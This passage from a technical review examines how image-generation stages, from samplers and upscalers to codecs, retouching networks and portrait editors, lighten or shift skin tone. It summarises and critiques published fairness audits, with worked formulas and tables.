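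Higher guidance weights also increased the skew in these models, as did adding fresh noise during sampling at intermediate noise levels. Adding noise near the start or end made almost no difference, which suggests that the sampler determines the colour somewhere in between. It is unknown whether a large generator determines skin tone at a similar point.

Roos and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the step count. Large steps cause numerical errors that can push an image away from the most common type, and fresh noise gives an image more chances to switch to that type. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment with the digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without fresh noise.

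### What sampler experiments leave to the data

When researchers change only the sampler and the mix of people in the images changes, the sampler caused the difference. These experiments show that sampling can affect the share of each race or gender, and they make a similar effect on skin tone likely. They don't show how much of the original skew came from the training images, captions, filters or tuning, because the trained network already combines the effects of all four. Kim and colleagues use "model bias" for everything that remains at a reference guidance weight, including any effect of the text encoder.

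Skin-tone bias is also hard to divide between the data and the sampler, because their effects interact. In the example above, guidance raised the light-skinned share of doctors from 80% to 99%. That 19-point increase required both the learned association between doctors and light skin and the high guidance weight. If the network had learned a share of 70% for doctors, the same as for people in general, guidance would have added nothing.

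Anyone comparing a generator's output with its training data should first try to remove the sampler's effects. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of sampling steps gives the closest view of what a network has learned, and a guidance weight of 1 removes the exaggeration that guidance causes. Any difference from the training data that remains under those settings must have another source, such as the network's own errors, later tuning, or a mismatch between the auditor's prompts and the training captions.

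## Compression, upscaling and face restoration

After sampling, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. Many users then enlarge the picture or run a face restorer, a program that sharpens blurred or distorted faces. Each step adds detail that its input doesn't contain, based on patterns learned from training images.

### Why one small face fits many people

Suppose a generated street scene includes a woman in the background whose face covers only 16 × 16 pixels. An upscaler that enlarges the face to 128 × 128 has to produce 64 pixels for every one it receives, and a huge number of detailed faces would shrink to the same small picture. If $y$ is the small picture and $x$ a detailed one, the upscaler has to choose $x$ from

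$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

$p(y \mid x)$ measures how well a detailed face accounts for the small picture. The prior, $p(x)$, is how common such a face is in the training data, and $p(y)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The less information $y$ carries, the more the prior matters. The table gives the probability that the woman has dark skin, for a balanced prior and a skewed one.

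| How much better dark skin accounts for the small picture | Dark skin in 50% of training faces | Dark skin in 10% of training faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 100 times | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 10 times | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| 3 times | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| No better | 50.0% | 10.0% |

The result also depends on how the upscaler uses these probabilities. With the skewed prior in the fourth row, a program that samples in proportion to them would give the woman dark skin a quarter of the time, while one that always picks the most probable option never would. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best answer for a program that minimises the squared error of each pixel is an average of all the faces that fit. This average is blurry and would have an intermediate skin tone.

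Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of pixels preserves each block's average colour, so some information about skin colour survives. But that colour depends on both the skin and the lighting, so an upscaler could match the small picture exactly and still turn a brown-skinned woman into a pale woman in shadow.

### PULSE

Menon and colleagues designed PULSE to produce sharp faces instead of averaged ones, using StyleGAN, a face generator trained on photographs from Flickr. PULSE starts with a random StyleGAN face, shrinks it, compares it with the blurred input and adjusts the numbers that control StyleGAN to reduce the difference. After 100 steps, it returns an invented face that should match the input when shrunk.

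PULSE often made Black people look white. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "White Obama" problem. Menon and colleagues responded by adding a discussion of bias and a model card, a short document that describes a model's performance and limits. They also tested several explanations. Neither searching a different region of StyleGAN's possible faces nor using many random starting points made an apparent difference.

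Their first public version also returned a face when the search found no match. In a later test on faces from FairFace, the search succeeded for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of White people and 87.0% to 90.2% of people in the other five groups. White people had the second-lowest success rate, so failed searches don't explain the bias well.

The researchers concluded that StyleGAN was the most likely source, citing an audit in which 72.6% of its faces looked White and 10.1% looked Black. This fits the formula, because enlarging a face 64 times in each direction leaves most of the detail to the prior. But they didn't retrain StyleGAN on other faces, so they couldn't show that a different prior would have fixed the problem.

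### The same upscalers with balanced and skewed training data

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues trained two versions of each of five upscalers. They trained one version on about 87,000 FairFace photographs, divided roughly equally among seven racial groups, and the other on "UnfairFace", a subset of about 20,000 of those photographs in which more than 80% of the people are White, as in common celebrity datasets.

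PULSE and pSp both use StyleGAN, but pSp directly predicts the numbers that control StyleGAN's output, while PULSE searches for them. Fair-pSp adds training steps meant to protect minority groups. Posterior Sampling and DDRM are related to diffusion models and are designed to sample from $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of possible original images $x$ given the degraded image $y$.

For the test, the researchers shrank 1,400 other faces, 200 per group, to 16 × 16 pixels and had each upscaler enlarge them to 128 × 128. A classifier then labelled the race of each result. One fairness criterion, representation demographic parity, requires the probability of keeping the original label to be the same for every group. Another, proportional representation, requires the output to have the same overall mix as the originals. With $k$ equally large groups and $p_j$ as group $j$'s share of the output,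 the distance from that mix is

$$\Delta = k \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

For seven groups, $\Delta$ runs from 0 for equal shares to 6 if everyone ends up in one group.

| Upscaler | Race label changed, UnfairFace | Race label changed, FairFace | $\Delta$, UnfairFace | $\Delta$, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
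| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 1.49 | 0.04 |

Of the five upscalers, DDRM had the most skewed output when trained on UnfairFace and the least skewed when trained on FairFace. The training data hardly affected Posterior Sampling, but its faces were often blurry. Balanced training improved both measures for every upscaler, but none passed a statistical test of either criterion.

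Laszkiewicz and colleagues judged skin tone only by eye, because they found ITA unreliable on these photographs. Upscalers trained on UnfairFace gave Black people and other under-represented groups considerably lighter skin, and the effect was most noticeable with PULSE, pSp and DDRM. Results looked closer to the originals when the training data was balanced.

When the training data was UnfairFace, however, the race labels changed most often for Southeast Asian and Indian people, the two rarest groups in that dataset. This suggests that a group's rarity in the training data matters more than how dark its members' skin is. Some of the changes may also come from the classifier confusing similar-looking groups.

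In another test, the researchers averaged many faces, shrank the result to 4 × 4 pixels and had three of the upscalers enlarge it repeatedly. The shrunken image holds so little information that the output should mostly reflect the prior. The published distances imply that, after training on UnfairFace, about 97% of PULSE's faces and 94% of DDRM's were labelled White, compared with about 71% for Posterior Sampling. UnfairFace is only a little over 80% White, so PULSE and DDRM seem to have amplified its skew. Training on balanced data didn't fully correct the skew in the outputs. PULSE then produced almost only Southeast Asian and Latino faces, and Black people remained rare in the output of the other two.

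UnfairFace and FairFace differ in size as well as balance. UnfairFace keeps about as many White faces as FairFace, roughly 16,000, but fewer than 4,000 faces from all the other groups combined, compared with about 70,000 in FairFace. The upscalers may have improved because the other groups made up a larger share of the data or because there were many more examples of them. Training on a balanced set of 20,000 faces would have separated these two explanations.

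### Fairness without a yes-or-no label

A race label can miss a change in skin tone. If a restorer gave every Black person the same medium-brown skin, a classifier might still label them all Black. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, propose a measure that should detect this, the Group Perceptual Index (GPI). It compares the distribution of a group's original pictures with that of their restored versions:

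$$\text{GPI}(a) = d\left(p_{X \mid A=a},\; p_{\hat{X} \mid A=a}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $\hat{X}$ is its restoration, $A$ is the group, and $d$ is a distance between distributions. A restoration method is perceptually fair if every group has the same GPI.

Ohayon and colleagues prove that if blurring makes two groups look more alike than they do in the originals, no restorer can achieve a GPI of zero for both. They also prove a result about restorers whose output as a whole has exactly the same distribution as the originals. With two groups that make up shares $P_a$ and $P_b$ of the pictures, and total variation as the distance, it reduces to

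$$P_a\,\text{GPI}(a) = P_b\,\text{GPI}(b)$$

If dark-skinned people make up 10% of the pictures, their GPI is therefore nine times that of light-skinned people, unless both are zero. Such a restorer might turn 45% of dark-skinned people light and 5% of light-skinned people dark. Dark skin would still appear in 10% of the pictures, so an audit that only counted skin tones would find no skew, even though the restorer had given nearly half of the dark-skinned people the wrong skin tone.

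The same restorer could undo part of a developer's work to balance a generator's output. If half of the incoming faces had dark skin and the error rates stayed the same, only 30% of the restored faces would have dark skin.

Ohayon and colleagues tested 11 restoration programs, including the widely used GFPGAN, CodeFormer, RestoreFormer and DiffBIR. Because common face datasets lack ethnicity labels, they used an image-editing model to make four versions of each celebrity portrait, showing a young Asian, an old Asian, a young non-Asian and an old non-Asian person. The programs performed best overall on the young non-Asian group. Most programs preserved the correct label about equally often for the old Asian and old non-Asian groups, but the GPI was clearly worse for the old Asian group.

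This evidence concerns age and ethnicity, not skin tone, since many Asian people have light skin and the non-Asian group can include people of any skin tone. The test faces are synthetic, and the researchers kept only those that a classifier placed in the intended group, so these faces may be more stereotypical than real ones.

The degree of blur matters for generated images. In one test, RestoreFormer++ preserved the ethnicity of both young groups well, and Ohayon and colleagues note that real degradations are often mild. A large generated portrait already contains plenty of information about the face, so the prior has little influence when the image is enlarged two or four times. Small faces in the background are probably most at risk.

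### Skin tone in neural compression

A neural codec compresses a picture with one network and reconstructs it with another, the decoder. Training minimises $D + \lambda R$, where $D$ is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, $R$ is the number of bits and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With very few bits, the decoder has to fill in missing detail, much as an upscaler does.

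Qiu and colleagues trained nine codecs on faces and tested them on photographs of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people labelled with Fitzpatrick types. Standard measures of distortion were nearly the same for all four groups. But as the codecs used fewer bits, a classifier became much worse at recognising the skin type of African people, while its accuracy for the other groups stayed about the same. The researchers also thought the reconstructions looked lighter.

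This measure detects only large changes. It counts the classifier's answer as correct if it is any skin type common in the person's racial group. For African people these are mainly types V and VI, so lightening someone from VI to V doesn't count as an error. The measure may also make the other groups look more stable than they are. Types III and IV are the most common among Asian and Indian people, and types II and III among Caucasian people, so a codec that pulled everyone towards type III would mainly register as an error for African people.

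The compression was extreme. The pictures were 64 × 64 pixels, and the lowest rates were around 0.02 bits per pixel, or about 82 bits (10 bytes) for a whole face.

The three diffusion codecs changed African skin types most, followed by the five variational autoencoders, and the one codec based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) changed them least. The order was reversed for eye shape, which changed most for Asian people. An architecture that preserves skin tone well may therefore distort other features. The ranking may reflect these particular designs more than the type of network, because there was only one GAN codec and the three diffusion codecs were versions of the same one.

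Training on racially balanced data had mixed results. Training one codec on FaceARG, which has similar numbers of people from four racial groups, reduced the skin-type gap at intermediate bitrates compared with training on the mostly white CelebA, but not at the lowest bitrates. Training on FairFace didn't reduce the gap and sometimes increased it, possibly because its poses vary more or because skin types are unbalanced within its racial groups.

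Training on African faces alone didn't remove the error either. Qiu and colleagues suggest that type V faces outnumber type VI faces, so the codec lightens the darkest faces towards type V. This could explain a shift from VI to V, but their measure counts that shift as correct. Their suggestion doesn't explain well why the classifier labelled so many faces as type III.

The classifier's own mistakes on blurred pictures partly explain the result. When the researchers blurred the original photographs without compressing them, the classifier gave more than 30% of African faces a skin type that is rare in their group, compared with at most 6% for the other groups. When they trained a codec only on African faces of type VI, the darkest type, the classifier still labelled 30% of the type VI test faces as type III.

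When one VAE codec compressed African faces at its lowest bitrate, people's accuracy in identifying the original skin type fell by 32%. The lightening is therefore real, but the classifier overestimates it, since its accuracy fell further.

At less extreme compression rates, the evidence concerns face recognition rather than colour. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed small face pictures to at most 1,024 bytes and measured how often a face-matching program made errors. With JPEG 2000, the gap in error rates between skin-tone groups grew by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points in their main comparison. With every other codec it grew by at most 1.7 points, and the errors didn't rise steadily with darker skin. A face can remain recognisable after its colour shifts, so these results don't rule out skin lightening.

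### The autoencoder inside latent diffusion models

The encoder and decoder in a latent diffusion model also perform lossy compression, so they could in principle have the same problem. Smith and colleagues call this step a bottleneck for rare skin tones, but they did not measure it. They also argue that the decoder can't recover what the encoder discards, and that this enforces a uniform default appearance whatever the prompt.

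The analogy with Qiu and colleagues' codecs is weak because the amount of compression is so different. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) describes a widely used version of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns a 256 × 256 picture into 4,096 numbers. Stored at 16 bits each, these numbers use one bit per pixel, about 50 times the lowest rate in the codec experiment. Mage-Flow's larger latents would use eight bits per pixel. Not all of those bits carry useful information, but far more of the face should survive than at the codecs' lowest rate.

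Skin tone is also one of the easier properties to preserve. It covers a large area and changes gradually, so storing it takes only a few numbers, whereas eyelashes and skin texture need many. The original training of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder penalised differences in pixel values, so a wrong colour across a whole face would add a large penalty. Developers then trained it further on a mixture of highly rated images and pictures of people, partly to improve faces. If those pictures contained few dark-skinned people, small errors in dark skin would have added little to the total penalty, so some bias is still possible.

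Generated pictures also show that SDXL's decoder can produce dark skin, which contradicts the strong version of the claim. In Lu's test, SDXL often produced darker skin than the prompt requested, and Wilson and colleagues found an average L* of 32.7 for its pictures of Black people. These results don't establish whether the decoder reproduces each dark tone accurately.

Tests of other face autoencoders suggest that latents retain at least some of the relevant information. In *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing* (2022), a simple classifier given only the compressed codes could partly distinguish between racial groups. Given a random pair of one African and one Caucasian person, it ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the codes retain some racial information, but not that they preserve skin colour accurately.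 In *VibE* (2025), one expert examined another face autoencoder and thought it performed fairly well across skin tones, but this was only an informal check.

The most direct measurements cover colour and detail in general. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) repeatedly encoded and decoded 179 pictures with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.2. Each round lost detail and shifted colours. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, quality fell by 12.48 decibels between the 5th and 25th rounds, roughly an 18-fold increase in squared error. They didn't break the results down by skin tone. Repeated rounds matter mainly for editing, because generating a picture from a prompt uses the decoder only once.

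No published study appears to have measured the autoencoder's effect by skin tone, though the test would be fairly simple. Researchers could encode and decode photographs of people from across the Monk scale and compare skin colour before and after. Lighting would affect this comparison much less than it affects an ordinary audit, because it would be the same in both versions. Until someone runs this test, the autoencoder is a possible source of small rendering errors but an unlikely cause of a large default or role skew.

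### Brightness, colour and relighting

No study appears to have compared how ordinary brightness or colour adjustments affect generated portraits across skin tones. Balestri notes that generators often add cinematic lighting and colour grading, but doesn't test whether these cause skin-tone skew.

A uniform adjustment can affect measurements unevenly. The two patches of skin in the earlier ITA example have L* values of 70 and 38. Brightening both by a third of a photographic stop (26% more light) raises the lighter patch's ITA from 51° to about 57° and the darker patch's from −37° to about −24°, so the darker patch is no longer classed as dark. Its ITA changes about twice as much as the lighter patch's, even though its L* rises less.

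Exposure can greatly affect how light or dark skin appears in real photographs. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes 150 photographs of one African American person, many of them apparently overexposed. An automatic method mostly rated the skin as types I to III. After colour correction based on the grey background, most ratings were types III to V. An automatic "brighten" filter could make skin in a generated portrait look lighter.

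*Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (Lee, 2026) provides the closest evidence on automatic retouching. Its main network, which is small enough to run on a phone, learned by restoring photographs whose colours a program had deliberately distorted. When Lee tested it on 70 distorted portraits, 52 came out too green: 5 of the 11 with dark skin, 22 of the 32 with medium skin and 25 of the 27 with light skin.

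The distortion itself caused most of this green shift. It brightened the portraits so much that over half of the skin pixels lost information about red. Even reversing the distortion exactly would have left nearly the same average shift. Lighter skin probably lost more red because it was closer to the maximum brightness, which may explain why light-skinned people fared worst.

Undistorted photographs show the network's own effect more clearly. In these, the network made the average skin colour slightly greener, and Lee flagged 42.7% of 70,000 portraits for a green tint. Similar networks trained on experts' retouching were close to neutral, so the training method seems to be the cause. ITA leaves out the green-to-red coordinate, so an audit that relied on ITA could largely miss such a change.

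Relighting programs, which change the light in a finished picture, first have to separate the skin's own colour from the light falling on it. According to *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (2024), methods for doing this tend to estimate skin as too light and compensate by estimating the lighting as too dim. For example, if skin reflects 20% of the light and the lighting has a strength of 1, a program might estimate 40% and 0.5, which gives the same brightness. If the user then asks for lighting of strength 1, the skin will appear twice as bright as it should.

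*True to Tone?* (2026) found that colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin when a program transferred skin tones from photographs to virtual humans and rendered them under several kinds of lighting. The program starts from photographs taken without colour calibration, so the errors in generated portraits may be larger or smaller.

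## Editing finished portraits

Users can upload a finished portrait to an instruction-based editor with a request such as "present this person as a senior executive". The editor generates a new picture, which should change the clothes or setting but still show the same person. Researchers can then compare the skin in the two pictures.

### How an editor redraws a person

Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe a typical design. Their model learns the distribution

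$$p(x \mid y, c)$$

where $y$ is the source image, $c$ the instruction and $x$ the edited image. An encoder compresses the source into a latent, and the program places it next to the noisy latent of the new picture. The network receives both at every sampling step, but it generates the whole new picture from noise, including the face. It preserves skin tone only as well as its training taught it to.

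Like Mage-Flow's editor, FLUX.1 Kontext starts as a finished text-to-image generator, with that generator's default skin tone, and then learns from millions of before-and-after examples. *Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han et al., 2025) lists eleven kinds of example, including portrait beautification, for which human retouchers edited some of the pictures. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), such retouching often smooths the skin, and standards of beauty vary between cultures. If the retouchers also lightened skin, an editing model could learn to lighten it whenever a prompt implies a polished appearance.

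Older editing tools use a simpler method. They add noise to the source image, then remove it with the new prompt as a guide. A setting called strength controls the amount of noise. At low strength the person stays recognizable but the edit may barely show, while at full strength the result is mostly a new picture.

### What a before-and-after test can show

An editing test compares each person's edited portrait with their own source photograph. But apparent skin tone can change legitimately between the two. For example, someone photographed in the shade should look lighter when an edit places them in a bright office.

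A simple model helps to separate the possibilities. Let $s$ be the lightness of the skin in the source and $t$ its lightness after the edit:

$$t - s = k\,(d - s) + b$$

Here $d$ is the lightness of the editor's default person, $k$ is how strongly the edit pulls people towards that default, and $b$ is any brightening that affects everyone equally. Suppose the default is 60 on the L* scale and $k$ is 0.2, with no general brightening. A person at 35 rises to 40, and a person at 70 falls to 68. If instead there is no default and everything brightens by 5, the same two people rise to 40 and 75. A test that included only dark-skinned people couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

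### The audit of three open editors

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (February 2026) audited FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-Edit and a later version of Step1X-Edit. The researchers chose 84 photographs from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They wrote 20 prompts, none of which mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Ten gave the person an occupation, such as executive, surgeon, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten concerned ageing, disability or hardship, for example by placing the person near a free food distribution. Each editor made one picture for each photograph and prompt, for a total of 5,040 across the three editors.

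Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared every edited picture with its source and rated the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the pictures showed lighter skin than the source. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

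The models also scored changes in perceived race from 1 (same) to 5 (complete change), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as a change.

| Source portrait | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 14.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 11.7% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 10.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Black | 15.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 3.8% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
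| East Asian | 1.7% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| White | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

On average, the editors changed perceived race in 14% of Indian portraits and 1% of White ones. Skin lightening was far more common, so most people whose skin became lighter kept their perceived race. The race changes don't closely follow skin tone either. Qwen-Image-Edit changed perceived race more than twice as often for Southeast Asian people as for Black people.

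The rating method probably exaggerates how often skin became lighter. When the two models' scores differed by one point, the researchers averaged them and rounded halves up. A picture rated "no change" by one model and "slightly lighter" by the other therefore counted as lighter, while one rated "no change" and "slightly darker" counted as unchanged. The instructions also gave both models the race of the person in the source image, which could have influenced their scores.

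Human ratings support a smaller effect. Three people rated each of 500 edited pictures, and their average skin-tone scores for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the models for the same pictures. Measured from the neutral score of 3, people saw about a third as much lightening. Their ratings did confirm that the lightening differed between racial groups (p < 0.001) and between White and other people (p = 0.020). However, those tests treat each picture as independent, and there were only 12 source photographs per group, so a few unusual photographs could have a large influence.

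### Describing the person in the prompt

The researchers also tested a way to reduce these changes. They used Gemini to describe seven visible features of the source person, including skin tone, face shape and hair, and a program put the description before the edit request. One description began with an instruction to maintain the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The researchers analysed the results for FLUX.2-dev, which had the largest race changes.

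Skin-tone scores fell by 0.72 points for Black people, 0.68 for Indian people and 0.03 for White people. The average reduction across the seven groups was 0.46, compared with an initial lightening of 0.64 in the sample. This suggests the editor can often reproduce darker skin when the prompt describes it, so an inability to draw the right colour can't be the main problem.

Race-change scores reportedly fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. The average reduction across the seven groups is 0.87, but FLUX.2-dev's average score started at 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1. So the average could have fallen by at most 0.62, unless the researchers calculated the reductions from a subset of worse cases.

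The descriptions also made the edits less successful, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. An editor that changes less of the picture usually changes less of the skin, so some of the improvement may come from weaker edits. A fairer test would compare pictures with equally successful edits. It would also include a prompt that describes everything except skin tone, to show whether the words about skin caused the improvement.

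### Earlier tests with colour measurements

Two earlier studies measured skin colour from pixels. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the older method of adding noise to edit 25 portraits per group from the Chicago Face Database. The edits showed people in two high-paid jobs (doctor and CEO) and two low-paid ones (dishwasher and fast-food worker). They then blended each set of pictures into an average face and measured its individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin.

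| Group | Original | High-paid, strength 0.8 (default) | High-paid, strength 1.0 | Low-paid, strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −17.7° | −11.6° | 17.8° | 2.6° |
| Black women | −15.7° | −7.1° | 21.7° | 8.4° |
| White men | 41.9° | 35.9° | 40.5° | 32.9° |
| White women | 39.4° | 35.1° | 37.7° | 31.2° |

At the default strength, Black people became lighter and White people became darker. A pull towards a default person can produce this pattern, but general brightening can't. The ITA gap between Black and White men shrank from about 60° to 48°, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.2 if ITA replaces lightness in the formula. At full strength, the gap was 23° and $k$ was about 0.6. The program often replaced the person altogether at this strength. A classifier labelled about three-quarters of the women edited into high-paid roles as men.

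The difference between high-paid and low-paid roles is harder to interpret. At full strength, high-paid roles gave lighter skin than low-paid roles in all four groups, with ITA higher by about 7° for White people and 13° to 15° for Black people. Stable Diffusion may associate high-paid jobs with lighter-skinned people. But lighting could produce much the same result, because offices and clinics tend to be brighter than restaurant kitchens, and the same brightening raises ITA more for darker skin.

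Saravanan and colleagues also edited generated portraits, and their results show that a change in exposure can look like a change in skin tone. The average face of the generated Caucasian men had an ITA of only 2.5°, because some of the pictures were murky. Editing them at full strength to show high-paid roles raised the ITA by 22.5°, more than the increase for generated African American men or women. Much of this apparent lightening probably came from better exposure.

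A year later, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, introduced a testing program called BiasPainter. They had six image systems edit 54 photographs of white, Black and East Asian people, using 228 prompts about jobs, activities, objects and personality traits. BiasPainter's skin-tone score is the change in the average brightness of the face, excluding the eyes and mouth, divided by 20 grey levels. The white and Black people in the source photographs differed by an average of 30 grey levels, so a score of 1 is two-thirds of that difference.

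Skin became lighter for some prompts and darker for others, but higher-status jobs did not consistently produce lighter skin. The editor InstructPix2Pix lightened skin for "CEO" (+1.20) and "banker" (+1.23) and darkened it for "taxi driver" (−1.62) and "bartender" (−2.18). However, Stable Diffusion 2.1 darkened skin for doctors by 1.17 and entrepreneurs by 0.96, and the profession that darkened skin most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was "astronomer".

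Lighting could plausibly explain several of these results, since bars are often dim and astronomers work at night. The score for "bartender" equals about 44 grey levels, more than the average difference between the white and Black people in the source photographs. Human checkers agreed with BiasPainter's findings on race, gender and age in 90.8% of cases overall. But for skin, they judged only whether the person looked lighter or darker, so their agreement doesn't show whether the skin or the lighting changed.

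Wang and colleagues also tried telling the systems to keep the person's race, gender and age the same. For the most affected jobs, this nearly removed the lightening in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but increased the darkening in InstructPix2Pix from −2.18 to −2.71. Because they chose the jobs with the most extreme scores, some of the improvements could be due to chance variation between runs.

### Smaller edits and repeated edits

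Prompts about jobs may cause larger changes than ordinary retouching because more of the picture has to change. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 Kontext has severe problems keeping a person recognisable when the new picture has a very different structure, such as a full-body shot made from a close-up. The paper suggests that most training examples for editing models involve only local changes.

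Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested smaller changes to hair, glasses, hats and pose. They applied four edits in a row with each of six editors and measured how well a face-recognition program could still match the person. For most editors, the results were similar for light-skinned and dark-skinned people. FLUX.1-dev did worse on dark-skinned people, but it lost more than 80% of the similarity score for everyone. Qwen-Edit usually did worst on light-skinned women.

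The editing models made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men, such as altering their hair or adding a moustache. In the mixed test, Qwen-Edit made 52 such changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 32 for light-skinned men. Nair and colleagues' results suggest that smaller edits preserve facial features about equally well across skin tones. But the results don't show whether those edits preserve skin colour, because the study didn't measure it and a good face-recognition program should still match a person whose skin looks lighter.

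Small errors can also accumulate when a user edits the same picture repeatedly. If each edit moved skin tone a tenth of the remaining way towards a default, four edits would remove about a third of the original difference. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that repeated edits made pictures less faithful to the culture they showed, even when standard quality scores stayed level or improved. Ren, Zhang and Xia report in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) that newer systems, including GPT-Image-2, still lose a person's likeness, especially over several edits. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a product meant to solve this problem.

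### Separating a default person from lighting and rater error

A learned default person is the most natural explanation for the race changes in the 2026 audit. An editor whose default person is White would change the perceived race of people from other groups but rarely that of White people. In the 2023 measurements, dark skin became lighter and light skin became darker, which supports the same idea for skin tone. However, an editor that gave every face a similar exposure would have the same effect on skin tone, even if it had no default person.

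Brighter lighting probably explains part of the lightening in the 2026 audit, since requests for a surgeon or a fashion model imply bright, even light. The source photographs could also have contributed to the gap between groups. The researchers excluded photographs with extreme lighting but didn't otherwise match the lighting, so if the photographs of Indian and Black people were darker, the same studio light would have lightened them more.

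There is less evidence that editors lighten skin because they learned to retouch portraits. Step1X-Edit is the editor with documented beautification examples in its training data, yet it lightened skin no more than Qwen-Image-Edit and less than FLUX.2-dev. It also followed the prompts less fully, which may have hidden a stronger tendency to lighten skin. Tuning with preference scorers may also contribute, since optimising images for some of these scorers shifts the perceived race of the people shown.

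Each explanation predicts a different result in a more tightly controlled test.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Default person | Recolour one portrait to several skin tones, keep the light the same, and edit each version | Skin tones converge, while the brightness of other objects stays the same |
| Brighter lighting | Request the same job in bright and dim places, with the person wearing a plain grey shirt that the editor must keep | Skin and shirt become lighter or darker together |
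| Learned retouching | Train the same editor with and without beautification examples | Skin becomes lighter only when training includes those examples |
| Rater error | Hide the person's race, shuffle the order of the two pictures and include unedited pairs | Raters report lightening where there is none |

These tests would also need colour measurements, which the 2026 audit lacked. They could follow *True to Tone?*, which compares the ITA of each virtual human's rendered face with that of its reference photograph. Running each prompt with several random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance. An edit that changes only a small background object would provide a baseline, since any resulting change in skin tone couldn't come from a requested job or lighting.

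## Studies that trace the bias to a stage

Tracing a skew through a whole generator, like the tests suggested for editing models, requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. To learn how an aesthetic filter affects skin tones, for example, a developer would build the generator twice, with and without the filter, and compare the people in the two sets of pictures. The web crawl, captions, network, tuning and sampler settings would stay identical.

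No one appears to have published this experiment for a large generator. Changing an early stage requires retraining the network, which is expensive, while changing a prompt or a sampler setting costs almost nothing. Clean experiments are therefore most common for the late stages, whether or not those stages contribute most to the bias.

### Dividing a skew between stages

Suppose that 15% of the people in a web crawl have darker skin, and that a filter, uneven captions and preference tuning each make darker skin rarer. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the share with darker skin divided by the share without it. The starting odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. If the three stages multiply the odds by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the final odds are

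$$0.176 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.064$$

which is a share of about 6%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the total change in log-odds divides exactly into three parts.

| Stage | Factor | Change in log-odds | Share of the total | Points lost, filter first | Points lost, tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.9 | −0.105 | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Captions | 0.8 | −0.223 | 22% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
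| Tuning | 0.5 | −0.693 | 68% | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The loss assigned to each stage depends on the order of the calculation when it is measured in percentage points (see the last two columns), but not when it is measured in log-odds.

This division only works if each factor stays the same whatever the other stages do. Suppose instead that uneven captions and a high guidance weight each multiply the odds by 0.8 on their own, but together multiply them by 0.4, not 0.64, because guidance exaggerates an association that the captions created. Removing either one from the combined system doubles the odds, so each seems to account for 76% of the change. Adding either one to a system without the other accounts for only 24%. The average of the two answers, which game theorists call a Shapley value, is 50% for each factor. Shapley values always add up to 100% of the change, but they are a convention for sharing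 credit between causes that work together.

Interactions like this probably occur in real generators. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) argues that the text encoder and the diffusion network share an entangled representation of people. Correcting only one of them can reduce the imbalance between groups but makes the pictures less coherent. This loss of coherence also complicates experiments, because it could cause part of a change in skin tones.

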